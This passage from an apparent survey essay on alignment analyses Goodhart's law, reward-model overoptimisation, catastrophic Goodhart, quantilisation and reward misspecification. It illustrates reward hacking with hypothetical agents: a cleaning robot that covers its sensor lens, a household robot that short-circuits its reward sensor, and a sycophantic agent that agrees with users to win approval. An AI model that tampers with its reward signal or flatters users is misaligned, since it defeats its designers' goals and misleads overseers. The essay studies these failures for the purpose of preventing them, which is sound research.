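*Epistemic Traps* recommends "Subjective Model Engineering", designing what an agent can believe instead of what it is rewarded for. If the lowest risk an agent can believe is above 45%, no evidence can lead it to exploit the flaw. The paper's experiments tested only prompts, but it suggests a separate risk module that cannot output a risk below a set minimum, training data with more examples of failure and caution, or disabling the parts of a network that represent a low chance of detection.

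The argument has some merit. In the sycophancy model, rewards guarantee honesty only if users approve of agreement less than half the time. A new group of users could break that condition, but a limit on beliefs would still hold.

But the right minimum depends on the rewards. The 45% threshold is calculated from them: (100 − 10) / (100 + 100) = 0.45. If the reward for a successful exploit were above 1,000, even an agent that put the risk at 90% would attempt it. The designers therefore need to know how large a reward each unsafe action could bring. They must also decide which actions the minimum applies to, since an agent that saw a 90% risk in everything would be of little use. Someone also has to specify the set of actions "deemed unsafe" with which the paper's definition of a safe system starts.

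In this game, a false belief can lead to the same choice as a change in reward. An agent that puts the risk at 90% values exploiting at 0.1 × 100 − 0.9 × 100 = −80. An agent with accurate beliefs would make the same choice if exploiting always had a reward of −80. The remedy puts part of the goal specification into the world model, where it can affect other decisions. If the system's owners asked the pessimistic agent whether their detection needed improvement, it would tell them that they already catch at least nine attackers in ten, even if they had never caught one. The safeguard works only if observations can't correct this false belief, as they normally could.

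A more natural repair for the sycophancy model is to give the agent separate approval rates for agreement and honesty. This corrects an error about the world without introducing another. If users approved of agreement 60% of the time and honesty 80% of the time, an agent that tried both answers often enough would learn to be honest. If the rates were reversed, the repaired agent would learn to agree with false beliefs, whereas the flawed agent could have remained honest as long as it agreed less than 25% of the time. The remaining fault is that approval is still the reward, so a more accurate model of what users approve of only makes the agent better at getting approval.

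## Goodhart's law from selection and from extreme values

An agent that gets better at earning approval can get worse at giving the honest answers its designers wanted. This is an instance of Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop tracking its target once someone optimises it. The economist Charles Goodhart was writing about monetary policy in 1975, but the pattern is more general and has several causes. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four variants:

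- Regressional: an imperfect score contains errors, so choosing a high score also selects for errors in its favour.
- Extremal: strong optimisation leads to unusual situations, where the old relationship between the score and the goal no longer holds.
- Causal: someone intervenes to raise the score, and the intervention breaks the connection between the score and the goal.
- Adversarial: other agents, with goals of their own, exploit the score.

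The regressional and extremal variants of Goodhart's law can occur when an agent only selects among options, without any intervention or opponent. In both, the agent errs by using the wrong model to predict an option's true value from its score.

### The best of 1,000

Suppose an agent scores 1,000 possible behaviours and picks the one with the highest score. Each score U is the sum of the behaviour's true value V and an error X, drawn independently from a standard normal distribution. The highest score averages 4.6. Half of the variance in scores comes from error, so on average half of the winning score is error, and the chosen behaviour's true value averages only 2.3. The errors average about zero across all 1,000 behaviours, but picking the highest score favours behaviours with positive errors.

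Bayes' rule predicts this. For normal distributions centred on zero, it gives

E[ V | U ] = U × var(V) / ( var(V) + var(X) )

With the correct noise variance of 1, the agent halves the winning score and expects 2.3. If it assumes a noise variance of 0.25, it expects 3.7, and if it takes the score at face value, it expects 4.6. It picks the same behaviour in all three cases and gets 2.3.

Smith and Winkler (2006), in *The Optimizer's Curse*, named this effect and showed that it occurs even when every estimate is unbiased. In their simplest example, three options all have a true value of zero, and each estimate has a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so anyone who trusts it will be disappointed by 0.85 on average. With 30 such options, the average disappointment would be about 2.0. The disappointment shrinks as the true values spread further apart, which still held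 after Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected an error in their simulations.

They recommend Bayesian adjustment as a form of "disciplined skepticism". *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (Mudd, Zaidi and colleagues, 2026) applies Bayesian methods to the same problem in A/B tests, the randomised trials that companies use to compare versions of a product.

When every score is equally noisy, the adjustment improves the forecast but does not change the ranking. The statistician Andrew Gelman stresses in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse is an over-optimistic estimate, not a bad decision. In KL-regularised reinforcement learning, halving every reward keeps the agent closer to its base policy but does not change which behaviours it favours.

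The agent cannot work out from the scores alone how noisy they are. If it assumes a value variance of 1 and a noise variance of 0.25, it expects the scores to have a variance of 1.25, and it would soon notice that the actual variance is 2. But it could explain this by raising the value variance to 1.75, and it would then expect the winner to be worth 4.0. To divide the variance correctly between value and noise, the agent needs independent information about how much the behaviours are worth to the designers.

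### When some scores are noisier than others

A wrong noise model misdirects the choice when the noise differs between behaviours. Suppose the noise variance is 0.25 for half of the 1,000 behaviours and 9 for the other half. An agent that assumes equal noise everywhere picks the top score, whatever level of noise it assumes. That score averages 9.6 and almost always belongs to the noisier half, but the behaviour behind it is worth only 0.96 on average. An agent that knows the noise levels divides scores in the quieter half by 1.25 and scores in the noisier half by 10. It almost always picks from the quieter half and gets 2.7 on average.

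The agent may also know that two noise levels exist without knowing which behaviours have which. A higher score can then indicate a lower true value. The expected true value is 0.78 for a score of 2 but only 0.43 for a score of 4, because a score of 4 almost certainly comes from the noisy half. *AISC team report*, a 2023 study from the AI Safety Camp research programme, gives a stronger example, in which each option's noise level is drawn at random. As the score rises, the expected true value increases and then falls back towards the average of all the options, so the best choice has a fairly modest score.

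Unequal noise seems likely in practice. Drake Thomas and Thomas Kwa point out in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?* (2023) that more complicated plans probably have larger effects on the world and are also harder to evaluate. They note exceptions, such as formal proofs, which can be both excellent and easy to check.

### A rule that works only in the usual range

Manheim and Garrabrant describe two ways extremal Goodhart can occur. In the first, the relationship between the score and the goal changes beyond some boundary, as when an instrument reads too low in winds stronger than its designers allowed for. In the second, a learned rule is too simple but fits well where data are common, and the optimiser applies it where data are rare.

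To see how a simple rule fails, suppose x measures how much harder than usual the cleaning robot scrubs, and x has a standard normal distribution under the base policy. The true value of scrubbing is x − 0.1x², so more pressure helps at first but eventually damages the floor. The designers learn a reward by fitting a straight line to people's ratings of the robot's ordinary behaviour. The best line is x − 0.1, which accounts for 98% of the variation in true value.

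KL-regularised training with this reward raises the average of x from 0 to 1/β, where β is the temperature:

| Temperature | Average x | KL divergence, nats | Gain in learned reward | Gain in true value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1.6 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 12.5 | 5 | 2.5 |
| 0.1 | 10 | 50 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.05 | 20 | 200 | 20 | −20 |

Moderate optimisation helps, but stronger optimisation removes the benefit and then does serious harm. The base policy produces an x above 5 only about once in 3.5 million attempts, so ordinary data contain almost no evidence of the harm. If the learner's hypotheses are all straight lines, more ratings of ordinary behaviour raise the probability it assigns to this line, because this line fits that behaviour best.

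A learner that also fitted curves could do better. With 1,000 ratings and a noise standard deviation of 1, it would estimate the coefficient of x² to within about 0.02, precisely enough to detect a true value of −0.1. But this works only because the curve bends the same way everywhere. If the damage began abruptly at x = 6, no analysis of ordinary behaviour would reveal it, and people would have to rate the new behaviour.

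### Light and heavy tails

Extreme errors can also come from ordinary noise if its distribution makes large values common enough. A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x eventually falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. Normal distributions have light tails. A draw from a normal distribution that is at least 4 standard deviations above the mean has less than a 1% chance of being at least 5 standard deviations above it.

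Thomas and Kwa explain why it matters how heavy the tails are. If value and error both have light tails, a very high total most probably combines a fairly high value with a fairly large error, because an extreme amount of either is much rarer. If both have heavy tails, a very high total usually comes from an extreme amount of just one of the two. When the error has the heavier tail, that one is nearly always the error.

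Independent, light-tailed error does little harm in KL-regularised learning. A reward error X multiplies the intended policy by exp(X/β), and if X is independent of the true value V under the base policy, this factor doesn't change the distribution of V. At a given temperature β, the agent therefore gets as much true value as it would with a perfect reward. When V and X are both standard normal, the average true value is 1/β. The error only moves the agent further from the base policy, increasing the KL divergence from 1/(2β²) to 1/β².

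With heavy-tailed error, the average of exp(X/β) is infinite at every temperature β, so the probabilities in the formula for the best policy cannot be rescaled to sum to 1. The posterior that KL-regularised control relies on therefore does not exist. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that an agent can then get an arbitrarily high average reward while staying arbitrarily close to its base policy.

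Their construction makes very high rewards slightly more likely. Suppose the base policy produces a reward above x with probability 1/x³. A new policy could copy it except that it exceeds some high threshold more often:

| Threshold | Chance of exceeding it, base policy | Chance of exceeding it, new policy | KL divergence, nats | Gain in average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 in a billion | 1 in 100 | 0.15 | 15 |
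| 1,000,000 | 1 in 10^18 | 1 in 100,000 | 0.0003 | 15 |

The reward gain stays at 15 as the divergence shrinks towards zero. If the reward were normally distributed, a divergence of 0.15 nats would allow a gain of at most 0.55 standard deviations, and 0.0003 nats would allow about 0.02. When the extreme rewards come from error and the true value has a light tail, the new policy achieves hardly more true value than the base policy. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart. This can happen even if the base policy matches the trusted person exactly, so it differs from the problem that Cohen and colleagues found in learned base policies.

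The theorem does not imply that training will find such a policy. Kwa and colleagues think that reward and divergence may instead grow together, and that the true value could then still increase. Engineers can prevent the problem by capping the reward, but this may introduce a different mistake. For example, financial returns have heavy tails, so a trading agent with a capped reward would have no reason to distinguish a large loss from a ruinous one.

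In tests for heavy tails on two open reward models, with 1.4 billion and 7 billion parameters, the rewards looked roughly normal in most samples, although one test on random text was ambiguous. The tests also included a search for inputs with unusually high scores. An agent that used the best input found 1% of the time would diverge from its base policy by 13.35 nats and gain only about 0.026 in reward, so it would do far better to choose high-scoring answers in the ordinary way. This is some evidence that those two models have light tails, but it is little evidence about newer models, and the search covered a tiny fraction of the possible inputs.

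### Measuring overoptimisation

If light-tailed, independent error is harmless, strong optimisation of such reward models ought to be safe. Experiments show otherwise. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton trained reward models on labels from a larger "gold-standard" reward model, which stood in for human judges. They then optimised against the smaller models, either by reinforcement learning or by choosing the best of n answers, and measured the gold reward. It rose at first, roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence, and then fell. For reinforcement learning, the curve had the form

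gold reward = d (a − b log d)

where d is the square root of the KL divergence, and a and b are constants that depend on the size of the reward model and its training data.

*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports the same pattern in direct preference optimisation and similar methods. With GPT-4 as the judge, this formula and a quadratic function of d both fitted the results well. The scrubbing example produces such a quadratic, but a good fit does not prove that the cause is the same.

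Kwa and colleagues suggest that these declines occur because error and true value are not independent. One of their examples shows that this dependence can have a large effect even when scores are unbiased at every level of true value. True values are standard normal, and scores have noise with a variance of 4 when the true value is between −1 and 1 but are exact otherwise. Among answers that score at least 5, those with noisy scores outnumber those with a true value of at least 5 by about 19,000 to one, and the average true value is only about 0.36.

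Raising the threshold further doesn't fix this. The average value approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues state, because answers worth nearly 1 need the least error in their favor to reach a high threshold. Their conclusion still holds, since selecting on an exact score would raise the true value without limit. Thomas and Kwa add that selecting on an unbiased score can do worse than choosing at random if the error depends on the value. This can't happen if the error is independent of the value.

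Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, made the most recent large measurement of how much optimisation a given amount of data can support. They used a gold reward model with 70 billion parameters and trained smaller ones, with 0.6 to 4 billion, on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. For each of 128 new prompts, they generated 8,192 answers, optimised against the smaller model to varying degrees and recorded the highest gold reward.

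They derive a ceiling for the expected gain from a simple model in which the gold rewards of possible answers are independent and normal, with standard deviation σ:

gain ≤ σ √( 2 min{ K, log(1 + 2pM) } )

K is the KL divergence, M is the number of comparisons and p is the share of possible answers relevant to a given prompt. The limit involving K holds because the base policy's choices don't depend on the rewards, so reaching unusually good answers requires moving away from its usual ones. The limit involving M holds because M comparisons cover at most 2M answers, and the largest of 2M normal draws grows very slowly with M.

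If p is 1, going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 raises the data limit by only 37%. Extra data also helped slowly in the experiments. For the smallest model with noiseless labels, a curve based on the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak reward, while a straight line in M explained 57.1%. The exact form is less certain, because a curve based on log M explained 99.0% and did slightly better than the square root for the same model when the labels were noisy.

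Aouad and colleagues recommend letting the KL divergence grow in proportion to log(pM). If the constant of proportionality is 1, ten times as much data would allow only about 2.3 extra nats. Their bound explains why the gains must level off, but a decline requires another cause, such as the wrong straight line in the scrubbing example. The study used another model's judgements in place of people's, so it does not measure errors that people and reward models share.

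### The dispute over Bayesian uncertainty

Since the right noise model removes the optimizer's curse, an agent with the right uncertainty about its goal might avoid Goodhart's law altogether. Stuart Armstrong argues for a version of this in *Using expected utility for Good(hart)* (2018). People care about five known variables and 100 out of another 1,000, but the agent doesn't know which 100. It has a budget of 1,000 to invest, with diminishing returns: an investment of 200 raises a variable to about 14, its square root. Some variables cost more to raise in Armstrong's version. If they all cost the same, three ways of stating the goal lead to these results:

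| What the agent maximises | Each known variable | Each unknown variable | Average of the 105 that matter | Lowest of the 105 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the five known variables | 14.1 | 0 | 0.67 | 0 |
| Expected average of all 105 | 8.2 | 0.8 | 1.17 | 0.8 |
| Expected minimum of all 105 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Accounting for uncertainty makes the agent devote resources to variables that only might matter. Maximising the minimum makes it more cautious still, and Armstrong prefers this because losing any one important thing could ruin an otherwise good outcome. But this extra caution comes from a claim about human values, which the designer had to supply along with the list of 1,000 variables.

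Abram Demski replied in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?* (2019), retracting an earlier claim that Bayesian reasoning defeats at least the regressional variant. Demski asks why a weighted mixture of slightly wrong goals should be safe to optimise when each is unsafe on its own. The mixture is also a slightly wrong goal. It may withstand more optimisation before it fails, but it gives the agent only a weak incentive to satisfy every candidate goal.

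For example, suppose the true goal has a probability of 0.4 and two wrong goals have 0.3 each. Plan A scores 1 on the true goal and 0.2 on each of the wrong ones, for an expected score of 0.52. Plan B scores 0 on the true goal and 1 on each of the wrong ones, for an expected score of 0.6. The agent chooses plan B and sacrifices the true goal completely, even though it is the most probable goal. If all scores lie between 0 and 1, the true goal is guaranteed some consideration only if its probability is above one half. Demski expects real cases to be less extreme, because plausible goals will often agree with one another.

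In the discussion that followed, Armstrong replied that this result depends on how heavily the true goal penalizes losses. If losing something essential counts as a disaster, the agent will avoid it even when the true goal is improbable. Suppose plan B scored −10 on the true goal instead of 0. Its expected score would fall to −3.4, and the agent would choose plan A.

This does limit the damage, but only if a goal's losses are steep enough to make up for its low probability. If the true goal had a probability of 0.001 and the two wrong goals shared the rest equally, plan B would have to score below about −800 on the true goal before the agent rejected it. A wrong goal with steep losses could also stop the agent from doing something harmless and useful. Demski agreed that further assumptions could help, but preferred to look for them in how the agent learns its candidate goals, since goals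 learned from the same data should have much in common. Demski doubted that even this would be enough.

Demski's reply also discusses calibration. An agent's forecasts are calibrated if no rule based on the forecasts alone would systematically improve them. The agent that expected 3.7 from the best of 1,000 behaviours and kept getting 2.3 was not calibrated, because multiplying every forecast by 0.625 would have corrected it. Bayesian updating guarantees calibration only under further assumptions, usually realizability, but a learner that checked its forecasts against outcomes could find this factor without the right noise model. However, the learner must be able to observe true values, and it can learn little about extreme scores that it has rarely seen. Demski therefore thinks that calibration helps a lot with regressional Goodhart but not with extremal Goodhart.

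Realizability, the condition that some candidate matches what people want, is the hardest to meet. People may not have an exact utility function for any candidate to match, and without a match, the agent's beliefs about the goal are not guaranteed to settle on a good approximation. *AISC team report* describes the result as Goodhart's law on a second level. An agent with ideal beliefs would be right to maximise expected value, but a real agent can only estimate those beliefs. The expected value it calculates is therefore another imperfect score, and maximising it favours plans that the agent overrates because its beliefs are faulty.

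Armstrong accepted that realizability is necessary, and hoped to secure it by defining the goal through the process that constructs it. Armstrong's *When Goodharting is optimal* (2019) lists conditions under which a Bayesian mixture of goals should be reasonably safe. The mixture must include the ideal goal and not give it an unfairly low probability. The designer must put all the candidate goals on a comparable scale, so that the agent doesn't favour one merely because it can produce huge numbers. The model must also include any diminishing returns in what people want. Armstrong considers the probability condition the hardest to ensure, because learning methods usually favour simple hypotheses and an ideal goal is likely to be complicated.

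In *Bayesianism versus conservatism versus Goodhart* (2021), Armstrong argues that the problem always remains if the model leaves out an important variable. If the agent's goal mentions only economic output and human survival, no weighting of the two will make it care about happiness. Putting a variable in the wrong category, such as treating something essential as merely desirable, is also dangerous. He thinks designers can be less careful about the exact weights, as long as every important variable has one.

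The same essay qualifies the earlier case for maximising a minimum. An agent with that goal considers only the worst-off variable, so if one variable is already in a terrible state, the agent will give up any amount of the others for a tiny chance of improving it. Armstrong now favours a Bayesian mixture in which the designer specifies how bad each loss would be, which again requires knowing what people value.

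## Goodhart's law from causal mistakes and from strategic opponents

Causal Goodhart can occur when an agent acts to raise its score instead of only selecting among existing options. *Embedded Agency* (2019) attributes the problem to relying on an observed correlation between the score and the goal when raising the score does not bring about the goal.

Suppose the cleaning robot has just cleaned a floor. As in the earlier example, the floor is now clean with probability 0.8, and the dirt sensor reports its condition correctly 90% of the time. If the sensor reads low, Bayes' rule raises the probability of a clean floor to 0.97. But if an engineer rewires the sensor so that it has to read low, the reading is no longer evidence of anything, and the probability stays at 0.8:

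P(clean | low reading) = 0.97

P(clean | do(low reading)) = 0.80

The do() marks a variable that someone has set rather than observed.

Manheim and Garrabrant give examples from schools. A teacher who trains general test-taking skills may raise the scores on two tests, but each score then becomes a weaker predictor of the other. If a teacher changes the grades, they become useless as a measure of learning.

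### A model that learns from its own guesses

Sequence models, such as language models, can treat setting a variable as observing it when they start to act. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, explain this with two boxes. One contains a prize and the other a frog, with both arrangements equally likely. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices and their results. The model predicts the expert very well. When it observes the expert opening box 1, it correctly infers that the prize is there.

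Now the model has to choose a box itself, with no information about where the prize is. It picks one at random, say box 1. If it then updates on this choice as it would on the expert's, it assigns probability one to the prize being in box 1, although the correct probability is still one half. If it had picked box 2, it would have assigned probability one to that box instead.

Let θ be the location of the prize, a the chosen box and o what the agent finds inside. The two ways of updating are

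P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) P(a | θ) P(o | θ, a)

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) P(o | θ, a)

The factor P(a | θ) describes how the expert's choice depends on the location. The model's own choice does not depend on the location, so Ortega and colleagues drop this factor and treat the action as an intervention. The agent then learns only from the effects of its actions.

They also simulated a choice among five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. A fallible expert plays the best machine 60% of the time and each of the others 10%. If the model plays a machine and wins nothing, the odds that this machine is the best, rather than any particular other one, should fall by a factor of 3. But a model that treats its own choice as the expert's also multiplies those odds by 6, so they double. After a win, it multiplies them by 18. Either way, the model becomes more confident in the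 machine it has just played. In two of three sample runs it settled on a wrong machine, whereas all three runs of the corrected model ended mostly on the best one. Three runs are very few, but the arithmetic explains the difference.

A language model can make the same mistake when it treats its own text as if a knowledgeable person had written it. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that guesses that cheeseburgers are on the menu. A customer says the menu has tacos instead, and the assistant accepts the correction, but it says cheeseburgers again when the customer repeats the question. They expect the problem to be small when the conversation contains a lot of information about the hidden facts.

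The mistake fits the idea of model misspecification well because the model's likelihood is right for the expert's actions but wrong for the model's own, and correcting it requires no further knowledge of the goal. Conventional reinforcement learning avoids the mistake automatically because it treats an action as selecting the distribution of outcomes, not as a random variable in the model.

The repair requires knowing what causes what. If choosing a box made the prize appear in it, the model would be right to become certain that the prize was in the box it chose. Data on choices and outcomes alone cannot distinguish that arrangement from the ordinary one. Ortega and colleagues also propose a training method in which the model acts and an expert who knows the hidden facts then reveals what they would have done. The expert must be available during training, because recorded demonstrations are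 generally not enough. Once the model departs from the recorded action, the rest of the recording no longer applies.

### The covered lens

A more accurate model leads to better behaviour in the case of the boxes, but not for every causal mistake. Suppose the cleaning robot still prefers low readings, and its sensor measures the floor through a lens. Covering the lens always produces a low reading. If the robot doesn't clean, the floor is clean with probability 0.2.

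| | Model omits the effect of covering | Model includes it |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted chance of a low reading after cleaning | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Predicted chance of a low reading after covering the lens | 0.26 | 1 |
| What the robot does | Cleans | Covers the lens |
| Actual chance of a clean floor | 0.8 | 0.2 |

The robot with the wrong world model does what its designers want, while the robot with the correct model covers its lens. The second robot correctly predicts that the reading will be low and that the floor is probably dirty, so it has no false belief that evidence could correct.

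Experience can turn the ignorant robot into the informed one. Suppose it starts with a probability of one in 1,000 that a covered lens always reads low, and rubbish sometimes falls on the lens before the robot has cleaned. Each low reading from a covered lens multiplies the odds of this hypothesis by 1/0.26, or about 3.8. After six such accidents, the robot expects a covered lens to read low 83% of the time, and begins to prefer covering the lens to cleaning. Bayesian updating has worked correctly, since the hypothesis is true.

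This is the hardest case of Goodhart's law to describe as a failure of inference. Manheim and Garrabrant point out that causal Goodhart requires neither uncertainty nor a wrong understanding of the causal relationships. The designers might know all about the lens and use the sensor anyway because they have nothing better. Often designers do wrongly assume that low readings will continue to mean clean floors, and Manheim and Garrabrant list mistaken causal understanding and lack of foresight among the reasons for causal Goodhart. But that mistake is in the designers' beliefs, not in the model that the robot updates.

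Another reply is that the success likelihood was wrong because it treated a low reading as success. This is correct, but it is just another way of saying that the designers specified the wrong goal.

Perhaps an agent should treat its reward readings as evidence about its true reward instead of as the reward itself. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) examines this idea. In one example, a household robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reading. The paper proves that without some assumption about how readings can go wrong, no agent can do well in every case. Every possible world has a mirror image in which good and bad states are swapped and the sensor's errors change so that every reading stays the same. The agent cannot tell the two worlds apart. If true rewards lie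 between 0 and 1, its average true reward across the two worlds is 0.5 per step, whatever it does.

Everitt and colleagues show that a Bayesian agent can do badly even if we assume that at most two states have false readings and that good states are plentiful. In the set of worlds they construct, the agent explores and then settles on the state that looks best given its prior and the readings. But the set also contains a world with identical readings in which this state is among the worst. With 100 states that might have false readings, the agent's worst-case loss is 0.99 per step out of a possible 1. This result is little evidence of how often such worlds occur. The agent can do much better if it gets reliable information about a state while in another one, for example by asking a person in the kitchen about the shower.

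An agent can fail without a false belief even if it does not tamper with a sensor. In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth analyses a model with no uncertainty. True value depends on several features of the world, the proxy counts only some of them, and raising any feature uses up limited resources. An earlier theorem by Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell shows that maximising the proxy then drives every omitted feature to its lowest possible level, since any resources spent on those features could instead raise one that the proxy counts.

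In Neth's example, true value is happiness x plus beauty y, and resources limit 2^x + 2^y to at most 20. If an agent starts with 3 of each and maximises happiness alone, it ends up with 4.25 of happiness and no beauty, so true value falls from 6 to 4.25. If it starts with 2 of each, true value rises from 4 to 4.25. Neth therefore proposes a condition called Actual Balance, which holds when at least one feature omitted from the proxy is above its minimum now and every state in which that feature is at its minimum is worse than the present one. Under this condition, maximising the proxy eventually does more harm than doing nothing. The result would be the same even if the agent knew every fact about happiness, beauty and resources.

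### When someone responds to the rule

In adversarial Goodhart, other agents exploit the score. Suppose a purchasing system chooses among 1,000 suppliers by their inspection scores. In old records, suppliers with high scores made good parts, so the system learns to always buy from the supplier with the top score. This gives suppliers a reason to fake their scores, and if even one of them fakes a perfect score, it gets every order.

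Here the system's model is wrong because its likelihood, P(score | quality), assumes a fixed source of data, but the scores now depend on the rule that uses them. A better model would include the suppliers' incentives. The system might then distrust perfect scores and choose the second-highest, but a supplier who knew this could fake a score just below the top. Anyone who can predict a rule that always makes the same choice from the same scores can exploit it.

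This is the basis of Abram Demski's argument for randomised choice in *Does Bayes Beat Goodhart?*. In game theory, a player often does best by choosing at random, with probabilities set so that an opponent cannot exploit the choice. Maximising expected value under uncertainty does not by itself give a reason to randomise, because for any fixed belief about the suppliers, some single choice is at least as good as every lottery. Randomising helps only because the suppliers can respond to the rule. Demski accepts that Bayesian reasoning can include such responses, but says that the simple argument for Bayesian uncertainty as a cure for Goodhart's law leaves them out.

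Demski adds in the comments that the opponent does not have to be real, because asking for a guarantee that holds whichever possibility is true is mathematically like playing against someone who picks the worst one. Everitt and colleagues give a related reason for randomising. Randomising would achieve nothing if false readings occurred at random places, but in their examples the false readings occur exactly where an agent that maximises the reading would go.

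Demski's example of a useful random rule is quantilisation, which Jessica Taylor proposed at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). A quantiliser ranks the behaviours in a base distribution by expected utility, keeps the top fraction q of the probability, and picks at random from what remains. No behaviour can become more than 1/q times as likely as it was under the base distribution. As MIRI's *New paper* (2015) reports, the expected cost of choosing from the top 10% is therefore at most 10 times that of the base distribution, and for the top 1% at most 100 times.

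The earlier robot with three behaviours shows how this works. Under its base policy, the robot covers the sensor 1% of the time, and the coded reward wrongly ranks that behaviour first.

| Fraction kept, q | Chance of covering the sensor | Average intended reward |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (base policy) | 0.01 | 1.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.02 | 1.28 |
| 0.2 | 0.05 | 1.65 |
| 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.30 |
| 0.02 | 0.50 | −1.50 |
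| 0.01 | 1 | −5 |

Moderate selection helps because it favours thorough cleaning over quick cleaning, while the fault remains rare. Quantilisation limits how much more likely each behaviour can become. A KL limit gives weaker protection because it constrains only an average over behaviours. The quantiliser with q = 0.1 is 2.3 nats from the base policy, but an agent that only had to stay within 2.3 nats could cover its sensor 64% of the time.

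Everitt and colleagues prove a bound on the loss of an agent that picks at random among states with high readings. They assume that the agent can stay in any state it chooses and that good states are common. If at most 0.1% of states have false readings, the agent should choose among roughly the top 3%. Its chance of picking a state with a false reading is then at most about 3%, and its average loss is at most about 0.06 per step, compared with nearly 1 for the Bayesian agent in the worst case.

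Random choice alone does not provide this protection. In another of their examples, one action leads to a good state, and many others lead to a single state with a reading that is slightly higher but false. An agent that chooses actions with probabilities proportional to the exponential of their value, as in control-as-inference with a uniform prior, nearly always ends up in the false state. Choosing between the two states at random would avoid it half the time. A quantiliser that sampled actions uniformly would do no better than the exponential rule here, so the protection depends mostly on what the agent samples.

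According to the essay *when to use quantilization*, quantilisation gives the best possible guarantee when the stated utility may omit arbitrarily large harms but no benefits, and the average omitted harm under the base distribution is limited. If the omitted harms have a known maximum, choosing the action with the highest stated utility can be better. If the stated utility may also omit unlimited benefits, only copying the base distribution has a guarantee, because a quantiliser might discard the actions that provide those benefits.

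Taylor also found that ordinary quantilisers do badly in repeated games. With q = 0.1, a single decision can make a harmful action 10 times as likely, but five decisions can make a harmful sequence 100,000 times as likely. *Embedded Agency* raises the question of where a trusted base distribution would come from, which is as much a problem for quantilisers as for KL-regularised learning.

Real opponents can respond to a quantiliser too. If one of the 1,000 suppliers fakes a perfect score, choosing at random from the top 100 reduces the chance of buying from it to 1%. But if 100 suppliers do the same, the system will certainly buy from one of them. Randomisation makes a single fake less profitable, but the system needs another way to limit the number of fakes.

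### Mixing several measures

Demski's essay leaves causal Goodhart aside. In the comments, David Manheim argues that randomisation and mixtures of measures can reduce it when there is no opponent. Causal failures often occur because the designers chose a measure that only correlates with the goal. If they are unsure which measure is causally connected to the goal, they can combine several. An action that brings about the goal should raise most of them, while a trick that works on one measure will usually not affect the others.

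Suppose the robot's designers base half its score on a low reading and half on whether its dustbin gets heavier. The bin gets heavier in 80% of cleaning runs and never when the robot only covers its lens. Cleaning alone now scores 0.77 on average, and only covering the lens scores 0.5. Doing both scores 0.9, so the robot will still tamper with its sensor, but it will also clean the floor.

Demski repeated the objection that a mixture of goals gives an agent little reason to satisfy all of them. Manheim accepted this in general but replied that causal uncertainty is a special case, because the true cause of the goal should raise more of the measures than most alternatives do.

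That seems right as long as no easy trick raises every measure. If the robot discovers that it can tip out its bin and collect the same dust again, it can cover its lens and score 1 without making the floor any cleaner. The robot again does worse as its world model improves. Neth also accepts that several proxies can help, but notes that they may all omit something nobody can measure. Manheim's own example has a similar limit. Someone who mistakes endorphins for the whole of human happiness might give them half the weight and still get a terrible result, because the original measure was so far from the goal.

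### Whether the diagnosis can be wrong

Almost any failure can look like inference under a wrong model if we have enough freedom to choose the model. If a Bayesian's model is correct, the average of the possible posteriors must equal the prior. Molavi (2025) shows in *Misspecified Bayesianism* that a wrong model can produce any pattern of posteriors for which the prior is a mixture of the average posterior and some other distribution. Every pattern meets this condition if there are finitely many possibilities and the prior gives each of them some probability.

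For example, suppose the robot always starts with a 50% probability that the floor is clean and always ends at 99%, whatever the sensor shows. We can describe this apparent wishful thinking as Bayesian updating, because 50% is the average of 99% and 1%. On this description, the robot expects good news half of the time, which would raise its probability to 99%, and bad news the other half, which would lower it to 1%. The bad news never comes, but the robot keeps expecting it half of the time.

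*Belief Updating without Complete Trust* (2026) restates Molavi's condition in a form that rules out any average posterior that gives positive probability to an event with zero prior probability. When a quantity has no upper or lower limit, Molavi's result also rules out posteriors with heavier tails than the prior. But Molavi concludes that testing for Bayesian updating may not be feasible in many settings, and that many apparently non-Bayesian rules look exactly like Bayesian updating under a wrong model.

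The claim is easier to test if we also know the agent's forecasts of its own future beliefs, which Bohren and Hauser (2024) consider in *Behavioral Foundations of Model Misspecification*. If the robot forecasts an even chance of ending at 99% or 1%, it may be a Bayesian with a wrong model. If it forecasts that it will always end at 99%, no Bayesian model can account for that forecast, because the average belief it forecasts differs from its prior.

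Molavi's theorem concerns beliefs, but explanations of behaviour are even less constrained, because a wrong reward and a wrong base policy can produce the same choices. Blaming a Goodhart failure on a wrong model is therefore testable only if the model is specified in advance, including which parts are claims about the world, along with a prediction of what correcting those claims would do. For Ortega and colleagues' slot machines, the prediction would be that treating actions as interventions leads the agent to the best machine, and it did. For the purchasing system, it would be that old records become a poor guide to the suppliers once the suppliers know the rule, which could be checked by comparing scores from before and after. For the robot, it would be that teaching it what happens when something covers the lens makes the floor cleaner, which is false.

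## Which errors data can correct

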